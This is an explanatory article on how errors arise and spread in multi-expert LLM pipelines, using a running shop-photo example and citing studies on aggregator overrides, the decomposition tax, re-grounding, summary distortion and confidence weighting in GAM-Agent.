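# Error propagation in multi-expert LLM pipelines where an aggregator overrides specialist outputs

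## What a multi-expert pipeline is and how its aggregator can overrule a specialist

A multi-expert pipeline is an AI system that divides a question among several modules, whose reports a final model, the aggregator, merges into one answer. Most such systems now run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. Many LLMs also accept images. The modules may examine different things in one photograph, search different documents or work on different steps of a calculation. The aggregator can leave out or reverse something that a module got right, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell. Error propagation occurs when a mistake at one step causes errors in later steps.

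### A shop, three reports and a wrong answer

Suppose someone gives a multi-expert pipeline a photo of a shop and asks whether the shop is open. The pipeline has three specialists, modules that each handle one part of the task and report a partial finding. The object specialist reports lights and an open door, the scene specialist reports a busy street, and the text specialist reports a sign reading "closed for stocktaking". The aggregator, the final model that reads these reports and gives the system's answer, answers "open". People counting stock need the lights on and may well prop the door open, so the other two reports are compatible with the sign. The sign settles the question, so the aggregator answered wrongly even though its input included the sign's text.

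This division of labour is realistic. *GAM-Agent* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses modules for object recognition, scene description and text reading. Specialists don't have to be different programs. In *CoLM* (2025), a scheme in which several models send draft answers to a central one, an expert may be a model trained for mathematics or code, or a general model with a prompt that assigns it a role. Assigning roles by prompt is easy to set up, but it makes correlated errors more likely. These are mistakes that several modules make together, usually because they share a model, training data or a prompt. If one model fills all three roles in the shop example and mistakes a reflection in the window for indoor lighting, the object report and the scene report may both describe a lit shop, and the aggregator will receive one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

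An interface is the point where one module's output becomes the next module's input. In the shop example, each interface carries a few words of text and no picture. A builder can pass more information through it by re-grounding, which means showing a later module the original question or source alongside the earlier module's report. Here the aggregator would also get the photograph. A builder can also attach an uncertainty score to each report, meant to measure how unsure the specialist is. However, the scene specialist may be almost certain that the street is busy, and that certainty has no bearing on whether the shop is open.

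Aggregators merge reports by selection or synthesis. In selection, the aggregator picks one of the specialists' answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) includes a selection prompt that tells the model to choose the best candidate and adds, "If all are wrong, pick the closest." An aggregator that follows this prompt will return a wrong answer whenever every candidate is wrong. In synthesis, the aggregator writes a new answer from the reports, as the central model in *CoLM* does. The shop question requires synthesis because each specialist has answered only a smaller question of its own.

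### What can happen to a correct finding

The table gives the possible outcomes, with the shop example altered to fit each one.

| What happened | In the shop example | Term |
|---|---|---|
| No specialist produced the correct finding | The text specialist overlooks the sign | Absent finding |
| A specialist produced it, but the interface did not carry it | A summarising step shortens the text report to "sign on door" | Loss at the interface |
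| The aggregator received it and dropped it | "Open: the lights are on and people are about" | Harmful override |
| The answer states it and then concludes the opposite | "A sign mentions stocktaking, but the shop is open" | Harmful override |
| The aggregator took over a wrong finding although it had the evidence to answer correctly | The text specialist misreads the sign as "open for stocktaking", while the aggregator also has the photo, with the sign legible | Adopted error |
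| The aggregator rejected a wrong finding and answered correctly | The text specialist reports that the shop is closed, but the object report places the sign on the shop next door | Helpful override |

The system answers "open" in every row, but that answer is correct only in the last. A score for the final answer therefore cannot distinguish the failures, which need different repairs. An absent finding is a correct finding that no specialist produced, so the aggregator cannot recover it by choosing among their answers. If no module read the sign, a better aggregator prompt will not help. In a harmful override, the aggregator drops or replaces a correct specialist finding and answers wrongly, so the repair does not require a better specialist. In an adopted error, the aggregator instead accepts an incorrect specialist finding. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies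 this failure in models that have sufficient evidence but still abandon a correct answer after reading one erroneous message.

*Large Language Models are Visual Reasoning Coordinators* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Cola, a system in which two vision-language models, OFA and BLIP, each describe a picture and answer a question about it. An LLM then gives the final answer based on their descriptions and answers, without seeing the picture. In one failure shown in the appendix, the LLM repeated BLIP's wrong answer, "no parking", even though the descriptions contained enough information to answer correctly, which makes this an adopted error. On another question, where the permitted answers were "yes", "no" and "maybe", BLIP answered "no", OFA answered "yes" and the LLM wrongly answered "maybe". One of the vision models must have been right, so the compromise was a harmful override.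 A third picture showed kayaking, which neither vision model mentioned. The version of Cola without extra training answered "OFA", the name of one of its own modules, while the trained version inferred "kayaking" from OFA's answer, "boating". An aggregator that synthesizes an answer can therefore sometimes recover a finding that no specialist reported from a near miss, which it could not do by selecting among the reported answers.

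The same appendix includes helpful overrides. In one example, both vision models answered a question about a picture incorrectly, but the LLM got the right answer from their descriptions. In another, about the position of objects, the vision models agreed on a wrong answer and the LLM still chose correctly. The descriptions offered no obvious clue, so this may have been partly luck. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

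Software bugs cause similar failures. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2026) collects 158 bugs from 34 systems that perceive an environment, plan and then act. The symptoms it lists include a wrong or incomplete record of the environment, a prompt that lacks necessary information, a plan that violates constraints in the record, and a plan whose stated reasoning differs from the action it calls for. These correspond roughly, in that order, to the first four rows of the table. They are similar only in kind, because these systems run their components in sequence and do not merge parallel reports. The sequence also explains why a failure in any component can, as Li and colleagues observe, "propagate downstream".

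An aggregator should sometimes overrule a specialist, and builders ask it to. The prompt in *CONCAT* (2026), a method for assembling teams of LLM agents, calls the aggregator "the top decision-maker" and describes it as good at "finding errors". *Learning What to Retain* (2026) likewise has its aggregator weigh the other agents' work, identify errors and commit to a single answer. An aggregator that followed every specialist faithfully would pass on all their mistakes, and it could not follow two specialists who conflict. A builder needs to know how many wrong findings the aggregator catches and how many right ones it discards.

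### Parts of an answer and votes on an answer

People often describe all these systems as teams of experts whose number makes them reliable. Whether number helps depends on what the experts are answering. Suppose that a question has three parts, that a different specialist handles each, and that the final answer is right only if all three are. If each specialist is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole is right with probability

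0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or 72.9% of the time. To bring the whole up to 90%, each part would have to reach about 96.5%. And this assumes a faultless aggregator. One that handles its own step correctly 90% of the time brings the figure down to 65.6%.

An ensemble differs from a multi-expert pipeline in that all its models answer the same question. Suppose three independent voters are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single voter and is right 35.2% of the time.

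So mediocre voters can produce a result more accurate than any one of them, while good specialists working on separate parts can produce a less accurate one. Independent errors help the vote but hurt the specialists' combined result. If the three voters always erred together, the vote would be right 70% of the time, no better than a single voter. If the three specialists always erred together, all the parts would be right 90% of the time instead of 72.9%.

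Neither sum fits the shop question exactly, because the answer depends only on the text report. If the text specialist reads such signs correctly 90% of the time and the aggregator then follows a correct reading 90% of the time, the system gets the right answer by that route in 81% of cases, however well the scene specialist describes the street. Counting reports would not help, because nobody asked the scene specialist whether the shop was open. Two of the three reports seem to favour "open", but an aggregator that counts the scene report as a vote is treating specialists with different tasks as an ensemble answering the same question.

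### From combined classifiers to modules that exchange text

The problem is older than language models. In the 1990s, pattern recognition researchers were combining classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of several classes. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) separated the case in which all classifiers share one representation of the input from the case in which each has its own. They tested the second case by checking the identity of 37 people with three classifiers, one each for a frontal view of the face, a profile and a voice recording. The classifiers' error rates, measured at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, were 12.2% for the frontal face, 8.5% for the profile and 1.4% for the voice.

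Adding the probabilities from the three modules cut the error to 0.7%, half that of the best module. Taking the highest single probability gave 12.2%, no better than the worst module alone. On handwritten digits, Kittler and colleagues found that multiplying the probabilities did worse than any individual classifier, because a single module that gave the correct class a probability of zero ruled it out regardless of the others. Similarly, in an LLM pipeline, one bad report could override several good ones. Because the earlier combiners were fixed formulas, anyone could work out from the numbers why a correct class had lost, but an LLM that reads prose reports has no fixed formula to check.

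Prose became the usual medium in 2022. *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) connected existing models through text without further training. To caption a picture, a vision-language model ranks likely places, objects and numbers of people, and a template turns the top entries into a prompt. A language model uses the prompt to write several captions, and the vision-language model keeps the one that it scores as the best match for the picture, an early example of re-grounding. On 100 test images, the method scored 44.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. The best earlier method with no training on the task scored 18.0, and a system with that training scored 152.4.

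*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the LLM more to decide. The LLM splits a request into tasks, picks a model for each from a public library, and writes the reply from the models' results. In a test of 130 requests using GPT-3.5, human judges found the plan reasonable in 78.47% of cases and the choice of models reasonable in 84.29%, and the system resolved 63.08% of the requests. If the two stages failed independently, both would succeed in about 66.1% of cases, which is close to the final figure. They may not be independent, so the match may be partly coincidental.

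Cola, from the same year, is again an ensemble, since both of its vision models answer the user's question. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures that call for outside knowledge, OFA alone scored 54.75% and BLIP 50.83%. Averaging their predictions gave 56.6%. An LLM aggregator scored 70.4% with two worked examples in its prompt, and 77.7% after training on the task. Part of the gap between averaging and the LLM may be due to the averaging method, which had to match free-text answers to the listed choices by a similarity score. The models were also small by present standards, with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in the LLM and under half a billion in each vision model. Still, Chen and colleagues showed that an aggregator that could overrule its experts could do far better than an average.

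### Why builders still divide the work

Many current models can take in the shop photograph whole, so a builder needs a reason to divide the task, such as access to specialised tools. Shen and colleagues argued that LLMs remained weaker than purpose-trained models on some tasks. When Zeng and colleagues added a module that supplied speech transcripts to a system that matched videos with captions, the share of videos for which it ranked the right caption first rose from 40.3% to 44.7%. Among videos with long transcripts, it rose from 41.5% to 54.9%. The transcripts contained information that the images lacked, which is the most favourable case for a specialist.

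Another reason to use specialist modules is that they can draw on private data. Zeng and colleagues point out that large pretrained models have no access to proprietary sources and that their knowledge becomes outdated. A module connected to a shop chain's own timetable could report today's opening hours without anyone retraining the model that writes the answer.

Whether dividing work among specialists saves computation is less settled. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) compares a specialist system for generating software agents with two general coding assistants, Cline and Roo. The specialist system used about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per agent and needed no repairs. Cline used 1,044,000 and Roo more than 1,500,000, before repairs. But the specialist system was designed for this kind of job and the other two were not, so dividing the work cannot explain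 the whole difference. Dividing the work can also add time, and Shen and colleagues list the delay from repeated LLM calls among their system's limitations.

A multi-expert pipeline can also make errors easier to trace. *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)* (2026) describes a system that computes legal indicators with eight agents, each of which records its reasoning so that people can find and correct errors. This is a claim about the design, and it holds only if somebody keeps the intermediate reports and reads them. In the shop example, if the log shows "closed for stocktaking" in the text specialist's report and "open" in the final answer, the text specialist did not cause the error, and only the interface and the aggregator need to be examined.

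## Whether to split the task, and what is lost when specialists write reports

Specialised tools, private data and readable logs can be good reasons to split the task, but the pipeline is still worth comparing with one strong model that is given the photograph and the question. A mathematical argument shows that, under certain assumptions, the single model cannot do worse. Those assumptions often fail, and the decision to split depends largely on whether they fail for the task at hand.

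### The argument for one model

Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single model can see, and M the messages that specialists write after looking at C. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* applies the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, to this chain. The specialists make M from C alone, so M cannot hold more information about Y than C does:

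I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shop example gives the same result without the formula. Anyone with the photograph could write the three specialists' reports, put the photograph away and answer exactly as the aggregator would. The best possible answerer with the photograph therefore does at least as well as the best possible one with the reports.

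Real models are not the best possible answerers. *PACE* (2026), which tries to separate the benefits of coordination from those of extra computation, gives two conditions for the bound to hold in practice: both systems get the same total number of reasoning tokens, and the single model does not reason worse as its context grows. External tools are one way round the bound. If a specialist looks up the shop's timetable, its report contains information that was not in the photograph, so M no longer comes from C alone. But a single model could often call the same tool.

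*Single-Agent LLMs* compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on text questions that require several facts, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions. Debate averaged 38.0%, a chain of workers 37.6%, and workers on separate subtasks, the design closest to a multi-expert pipeline, 34.2%. However, on one set Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% as a chain. The single agent also fell behind with only 100 tokens, though no design produced much reasoning at that budget. On these tasks, splitting the work brought no general gain when token budgets were equal.

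### When a long input changes the result

Models often reason worse as their context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) turns this into a trade-off that a builder can measure. It treats a task as a chain of steps. A single model carries all its earlier work in its context, so its risk of failing a step rises along the chain. Fresh agents start from a short summary, which keeps their risk low, but every handoff loses something. If each loss is measured as the negative logarithm of a success probability, the losses along the chain add up.

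Their illustration is a ledger with one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The loss at a context of c tokens is 0.002 + 0.000005c, and each handoff adds 0.02. The single model therefore loses 0.007 + 0.002t at step t. An agent that handles one transaction from a summary has a context of 1,700 tokens and loses 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff. The single model loses more per step from the 12th step onwards. By then the pipeline has accumulated losses from several unnecessary handoffs, so its total loss is lower only on ledgers of 22 or more transactions. If the model's accuracy did not fall with context length, the pipeline's total loss would never be lower.

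Anchan and Sen chose those numbers to be plausible. On a real ledger task, they measured both losses for one model and predicted that agents doing five steps each would start to win at a depth of 10 steps. The divided system won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the forecast. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the break-even point is still a prediction. They also cite Jwalapuram and colleagues, who found that a decomposition designed by experts raised GPT-5's score on a context-heavy task from 57.0 to 96.5. In the same work, six automated multi-agent frameworks almost always did worse than sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer.

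One photograph and one short question fit easily in a model's context, so splitting the task in the shop pipeline is justified only if a specialist catches something a single model misses. Splitting is easier to justify when a pipeline has to read hundreds of pages of filings.

### The decomposition tax

Anchan and Sen treat a handoff's cost as a single number. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, tried to find out what that cost consists of. Their main pipeline solves a mathematics problem in four stages, each of them one call to the same model. The opening stage lists the numerical quantities and the question, a later one writes the arithmetic expressions, and the last gives the answer. They ran it in two versions, or arms. In the strict arm, each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. In the full arm, they re-grounded every stage by showing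 it the original problem as well. The model, the stages, their prompts and the limit on output were the same in both, so the difference in accuracy is the price of hiding the problem:

TAX = acc(full) − acc(strict)

They measured this decomposition tax on 21 open-weight models, using 200 problems for each combination of model, pipeline and benchmark. The benchmarks were GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

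The largest tax, the gain from re-grounding over the strict arm, was 40.5 points, for Google's gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The model solved 15.0% of the problems (30 of 200) in the strict arm and 55.5% (111) with re-grounding. Given the whole problem in a single call, it solved 79.5% (159). Re-grounding therefore closed about 63% of the 64.5-point gap between the strict pipeline and the single call, leaving 24 points.

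Those 24 points matter when deciding whether to split a task, because the pipeline did much worse than the model on its own even though every stage received the whole problem. Across all the cells that Bu and colleagues compared, the re-grounded pipeline averaged 7.0 points below a single call, and the gap averaged 12.0 points on the four-stage design. Re-grounding therefore makes sense only as a repair for a pipeline that a builder needs for some other reason.

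The tax was common, though usually smaller. Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Newer models were also affected. For example, gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in one call but lost 37.0 points in the pipeline.

The full arm reads more text, and a longer prompt might itself lead a model to work more carefully, so Bu and colleagues ran a placebo test on GSM-Hard. They showed each stage a copy of the problem with the layout intact but at most one word left visible. This placebo carried at least 60% of the extra tokens but recovered none of the lost accuracy, with changes of −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models tested. Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of it either. The missing content therefore explains the tax better than the missing length does, at least on GSM-Hard, since MATH-500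 had no placebo. Nobody ran the more demanding test of giving the strict pipeline the extra tokens to spend on more reasoning.

### What the sender keeps, and where to show the source again

Bu and colleagues then varied what one stage had to pass on, and in what form. Under the condensing instruction, the stage had to pass on "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The preserving instruction also required "every relationship stated between them". The table gives the resulting tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500 in a three-stage pipeline.

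| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

Adding the clause about relationships cut the tax on a list from 36.5 to 7.0 points. It lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

A list can do such damage by leaving out how its items are related. For the problem "Ana picked 12 apples, three times as many as Ben. How many did Ben pick?", a list of quantities might contain "12 apples", "3 times" and "Ben's apples". Every item is accurate, but the list doesn't show whether Ben picked 4 or 36. Similarly, an object specialist that reports "door, lights, sign" leaves out which shop's door the sign hangs on.

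If only one later module can be shown the source, experiments by Bu and colleagues favor the one after the point where information is lost over the earliest one, even though everything downstream depends on the earliest. They built a pipeline with one lossy interface in the middle and re-grounded either the stage before it or the stage after it by showing that stage the source. On gemma-3-12B, re-grounding the stage after the interface recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that re-grounding every stage recovered, while re-grounding the stage before it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Re-grounding the later stage worked better on all seven models and both benchmarks, and on MATH-500 re-grounding the earlier stage was worse than no re-grounding on all seven. The earlier stage still has to send what it learned from the source through the lossy interface. In the shop pipeline, the aggregator comes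 after the loss, so it should get the photograph.

Bu and colleagues also hoped to predict from the prompts alone which stages would benefit from re-grounding. Their rule was that a stage told to output only an expression would benefit and a stage allowed to reason step by step would not. Before running two new pipelines, they sealed seven predictions, four of which could separate this rule from a simpler rival. The rule was wrong on three of the four, and the fourth was void. In one of the new pipelines, the stage that was free to reason benefited more on every model. For gemma-3-12B, re-grounding that stage gained 46.0 points, against 9.0 for the restricted one. A builder therefore has to re-ground one stage at a time and measure the result. The failure is also a reason to be less confident in the other findings. Bu and colleagues had first registered predictions for a different claim,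 about software that would choose which stages to re-ground, and they withdrew that set after the experiments had ended.

All of this comes from mathematics problems and models of at most 24 billion parameters, in pipelines that pass a single message down a line. Only one other task gave clean measurements, and the tax was smaller there in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the tax was 27.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on the other task. The 40.5-point figure should therefore not be applied to a pipeline that merges reports about a photograph. The advice about relationships and re-grounding is more likely to transfer, because it concerns what a message leaves out, but it also needs testing.

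### Errors that become harder to see

The decomposition experiments involved no planted errors, and the losses came from omission. Reports can also pass on false information, which may become harder to spot with each rewrite. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this in a pipeline of four agents that analyse company filings. A researcher extracts figures, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions immediately after the researcher's step, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

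They illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher gives $71.2 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer blames supply chains for the rise, and the reviewer, with nothing to check against, approves the result. In their Markov model, the error passes through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. The chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. They put the chance that an error escapes a check at 24.6% at the first boundary between states, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third.

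The direction is plausible, but the percentages need careful reading. The three checks mostly caught the same errors. The first alone caught 75.4% and all three together caught 76.9%, so 23.1% escaped. Multiplying the percentages together implies that only 10.6% would escape. The 89.3% is also inflated, because only 24.6% of the planted errors remained in the text after the earlier checks, so the last check could not have caught many.

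The timing of checks strongly affected how many errors reached the final reports. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the end. A check after the last agent reduced this only to 58.4%, while the same check after every agent reduced it to 16.2%. Singh and Pawar conclude that by the end the pipeline has destroyed the information needed for checking, which is part of the explanation. In a separate run, GPT-4o, working without reference figures, detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the reviewer's. A program that compared the numbers with reference values detected 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively.

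But two thirds is still a lot to find in a finished report. The end check hardly helped because it could flag an error, but no later agent remained to correct it. A final check that could send the report back might have done far better than 58.4%, but Singh and Pawar did not try one. Their checks also compared figures with known correct values, which a builder will rarely have for a new question. Even with those values, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one in 87 of 266 interventions. They sensibly suggest placing checks wherever a branching pipeline merges its reports, which in the shop example means before the aggregator writes anything, but they tested only a straight line of agents.

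### Reading the text or seeing the picture

When the source is a photograph, the first interface turns it into words, and a fluent description can miss a detail that matters. *Read Before You Use* (2026) tested this on 245 stored memories that contained enough information to answer a question. After model-written captions replaced the images, only 60.8% of the memories still contained enough information with one captioning model, and 67.3% with another. One caption described the dates on a whiteboard but omitted that some were crossed out, which was needed to answer the question.

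A poor caption might only show that the captioning model was poor. In *ReViCo*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out for written text by using perfect transcriptions made by people. They collected 1,229 photographs of signs, menus and labels, some with spelling mistakes, and asked models to find and correct the mistakes. For instance, a piece of cardboard on a bicycle reads "SEAL" where the seller meant "SALE". In one condition a language model received the transcription, and in the other a model received the photograph. The table compares three sizes of the Qwen3-VL model on correcting individual words or characters, scored by F1, which combines the share of corrections that were right with the share of mistakes that the model corrected.

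| Model size (parameters) | Perfect text, no image | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 23.6 | 19.0 |
| 32 billion | 27.3 | 32.7 |
| 235 billion | 31.7 | 35.1 |

The smallest model did better with the text, probably because it misread so much of the image. The larger models did better with the image, even though the text was a perfect transcription. The test favours images by design, since annotators chose mistakes that could be resolved only by seeing the surrounding scene. But the shop question also depends on the scene, because where a sign hangs affects what it means for the answer.

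The strongest models that Zhang and colleagues tested with images scored far higher, with 83.7 for ByteDance's Seed-2.0 and 80.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to describe the scene before making corrections, while it could still see the photograph. This raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score from 35.1 to 48.9 and lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's from 10.6 to 5.6. A written description can therefore help a capable model that still has the picture.

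Results from older models point the same way, with one exception. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OCR-Reasoning Benchmark*, gave language models text extracted from images by optical character recognition (OCR) software instead of the images themselves. On 1,069 questions about text-rich images, a 32-billion-parameter model with the extracted text scored 26.5%, while a vision model of the same size scored 36.2%. However, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 33.3% from the text alone, ahead of GPT-4o's 30.7% with the images. A strong reasoner with a lossy report can beat a weaker one with the source, so a builder should compare the pipeline with the best single model available, not just the one the pipeline uses.

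The best evidence here for specialists comes from a system that could still consult the image after converting it to text. *Diagnosing Visual Reasoning* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model tools for OCR and captioning, a module that answers questions about the image, and a Python interpreter. With a 7-billion-parameter vision model behind the visual tools, the system scored 68.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, compared with 58.6% for the vision model alone. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, it scored 74.2%, compared with 68.2%.

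Bi and colleagues also examined 100 wrong answers. The share involving text-reading errors fell from 38% with the vision model alone to 19% with the tools. Some of the gain may have come from the language model that the system added to do the reasoning, rather than from the specialists.

Removing one component at a time gives a builder more useful information. Without OCR, the MathVista score fell to 66.7%, so the rest of the pipeline did worse there than the undivided vision model. Without backtracking, the ability to return to an earlier step and query a tool again, the MMMU score fell from 68.9% to 60.8%, the largest drop of any removal on that benchmark. Because the language model could query a tool again when something did not fit, an omission in the first report did much less harm than in *ReViCo* and *OCR-Reasoning Benchmark*, where the model had to work from one fixed transcription.

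### Accurate summaries that change a decision

A report can be true in every sentence and still lead the aggregator to a different answer than the full source would. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with investment documents in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US companies. GPT-5.4-mini compressed each into 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models then judged whether the evidence pointed to a falling, level or rising share price, roughly a decision to sell, hold or buy.

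Decisions based on the summary differed from decisions based on the source for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of that is noise, because a model may change its answer when it rereads the same document. Lee and colleagues found that rereading alone changed the decision for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. The summaries changed decisions about four times as often as rereading did.

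The summaries mostly dropped the facts a reader needs to interpret the headline, such as a caveat, a comparison with last year or an offsetting cost. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context to summaries that had changed the decision, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16% to 19%. The missing context is therefore part of the cause, though most of the changed decisions did not revert when it was added.

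In one case, small differences between two summaries led to different judgments. Managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin had described the missile-defence project Golden Dome as an opportunity that they could not yet quantify. One summary described Golden Dome and munitions as "the main new upside", while another kept the uncertainty and added a warning about older programmes. The confident summary led to a prediction that the price would rise, while the cautious summary and the full transcript both led to a neutral judgment.

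Lee and colleagues then changed the prompt so that the compressor kept the comparison or caveat that gave each point its meaning. With the same limit of 20 bullets, changed decisions fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings. For calls they fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Allowing up to 40 bullets did not bring the rate down to the rereading level, so extra length is not enough. The measure uses the decision based on the full document as the standard, and that decision may be wrong.

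### What a specialist's report should contain

No experiment described here tested a complete format for specialist reports, but the separate results are fairly consistent with each other. In the shop example, "sign on door" gives too little detail. A more useful text report would be: "Handwritten sign inside the glass door of the shop in the centre: 'closed for stocktaking'. A smaller line below it, possibly a date, is too blurred to read. Crop of the sign attached."

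The exact words come first because a raw observation is easier to check than a conclusion drawn from it, as Singh and Pawar's planted figures showed. If the specialist had written only "the shop is closed", the aggregator could not tell whether the specialist had read a clear sign or guessed from a dark window. The position ties the sign to the right shop, and gemma-3-12B lost many points when a list left out this kind of relationship. The blurred line is the kind of caveat that Lee and colleagues found missing, and here it could reverse the answer, since the stocktaking may have been last week. Mentioning it also distinguishes an unreadable date from an absent one, which would look identical in a report that listed only what the specialist could read.

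The crop lets the aggregator check the source where the written description may have lost detail. Sending the whole photograph is better still, if the system can do it. The specialist should also receive the user's question, because without it the specialist has no basis for choosing which details to report. In the investment study, the improved prompt specified the decision that the compressor's bullets would support. The aggregator may still misuse a careful report, which is a separate problem.

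A builder can test a report format before building the rest of the system. *CaptionQA* (2025) judges a caption by whether a language model that sees only the caption can answer questions about the image. Similarly, the builder can have the pipeline's aggregator answer a set of questions once from the source and once from the reports, and count how often the answer changes. The aggregator should also answer from the source a second time, as in the investment study, so that the builder doesn't blame the reports for changes it would have made anyway.

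## Weighting specialists by confidence: a worked case with three visual experts

Even when a report is careful, the aggregator still has to determine how much weight to give it. Many systems use an uncertainty score, giving more weight to reports from specialists with lower uncertainty. GAM-Agent, the system with object, scene and text specialists, is a useful example because its designers, Zhang and colleagues, published its formulas, prompts and default settings, along with two questions it got wrong.

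### From a photograph to an answer

The three specialists are copies of one vision-language model with different prompts. Each receives the whole image and the user's question. The system then uses one of two methods to give each report an uncertainty score U between 0 and 1.

If the model exposes the probabilities of its tokens, GAM-Agent averages its hesitation over all T tokens of the report:

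U = (1/T) × Σ [0.5 × H + 0.5 × (1 − gap)]

H is the entropy at each token, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The gap is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. If a token has only two possible values, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it contributes about 0.26 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.5 each, it contributes about 0.85.

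GPT-4o's interface did not provide these probabilities, so for that model GAM-Agent counts hedging words such as "might" and "possibly". It weights them by strength, divides by the length of the report to get a density ρ, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

U = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(ρ − offset)))

Both methods measure how hesitantly the model worded its report. Neither checks the report against the picture.

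The scores then become weights:

w_i = exp(−βU_i) / Σ_j exp(−βU_j)

The weights add up to 1, and β sets how strongly they depend on uncertainty. At the default of β = 1.5, a specialist with an uncertainty score of 0 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with a score of 1.

GAM-Agent's aggregator, an integrating model, drafts an answer from the picture, the question, the reports and the weights. The system also computes its overall uncertainty, Σ w_i U_i, and a conflict score based on how much the specialists' claims, evidence and logic agree. On image questions with open models, a debate starts if the overall uncertainty exceeds 0.45 or the conflict score exceeds 0.55.

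In a debate, the specialists argue over the disputed claims, each of which is linked to a region of the picture. Three critics, usually more copies of the same model, check facts, completeness and logic. After each round, the system recalculates the weights and the aggregator rewrites the answer. The debate ends after three rounds, or sooner if overall uncertainty drops below 0.15 or changes by less than 0.01.

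### An aggregator with permission to add

GAM-Agent's aggregator receives weights alongside prose, but unlike in the older classifier combiners, no formula determines how a weight of 0.36 affects the answer. The published aggregator prompt doesn't mention weights. Its instructions are to preserve good expert opinions, resolve contradictions, add "your own insight if needed to enhance the final output," and avoid "referencing the integration process or individual experts."

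An aggregator that is allowed to add insight can also override the specialists. In the shop example, it could drop the sign in favour of its own insight and still follow its instructions. It could also correct a sign that the text specialist had misread. Under the prompt, it doesn't have to give a reason or evidence in either case.

Because the prompt bans any mention of the experts, a user who reads "The shop is open" cannot tell whether a specialist reported this or the aggregator supplied it, or whether another specialist disagreed. Builders can keep the user's answer clean and still require a separate record that links each claim to a specialist's report and lists the findings the aggregator rejected. Zhang and colleagues present the prompt as a general example to combine with task instructions, so their benchmark runs may have used a fuller version.

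### What the system gained, and from which part

Zhang and colleagues presented GAM-Agent at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The table shows GAM-Agent's accuracy on MMMU and on MMBench, a test of visual perception and reasoning.

| Model | MMMU, alone | MMMU, GAM-Agent | MMBench, alone | MMBench, GAM-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.82% | 58.93% | 82.61% | 89.02% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.24% | 70.98% | 88.39% | 91.82% |
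| InternVL3-14B | 67.09% | 72.26% | 83.54% | 90.15% |
| InternVL3-78B | 72.18% | 75.01% | 87.65% | 91.53% |
| GPT-4o (version 0513) | 68.97% | 71.91% | 83.13% | 87.04% |

The smaller models gained the most. All five models are well behind current ones, and the gains may be smaller for a model that already makes fewer mistakes.

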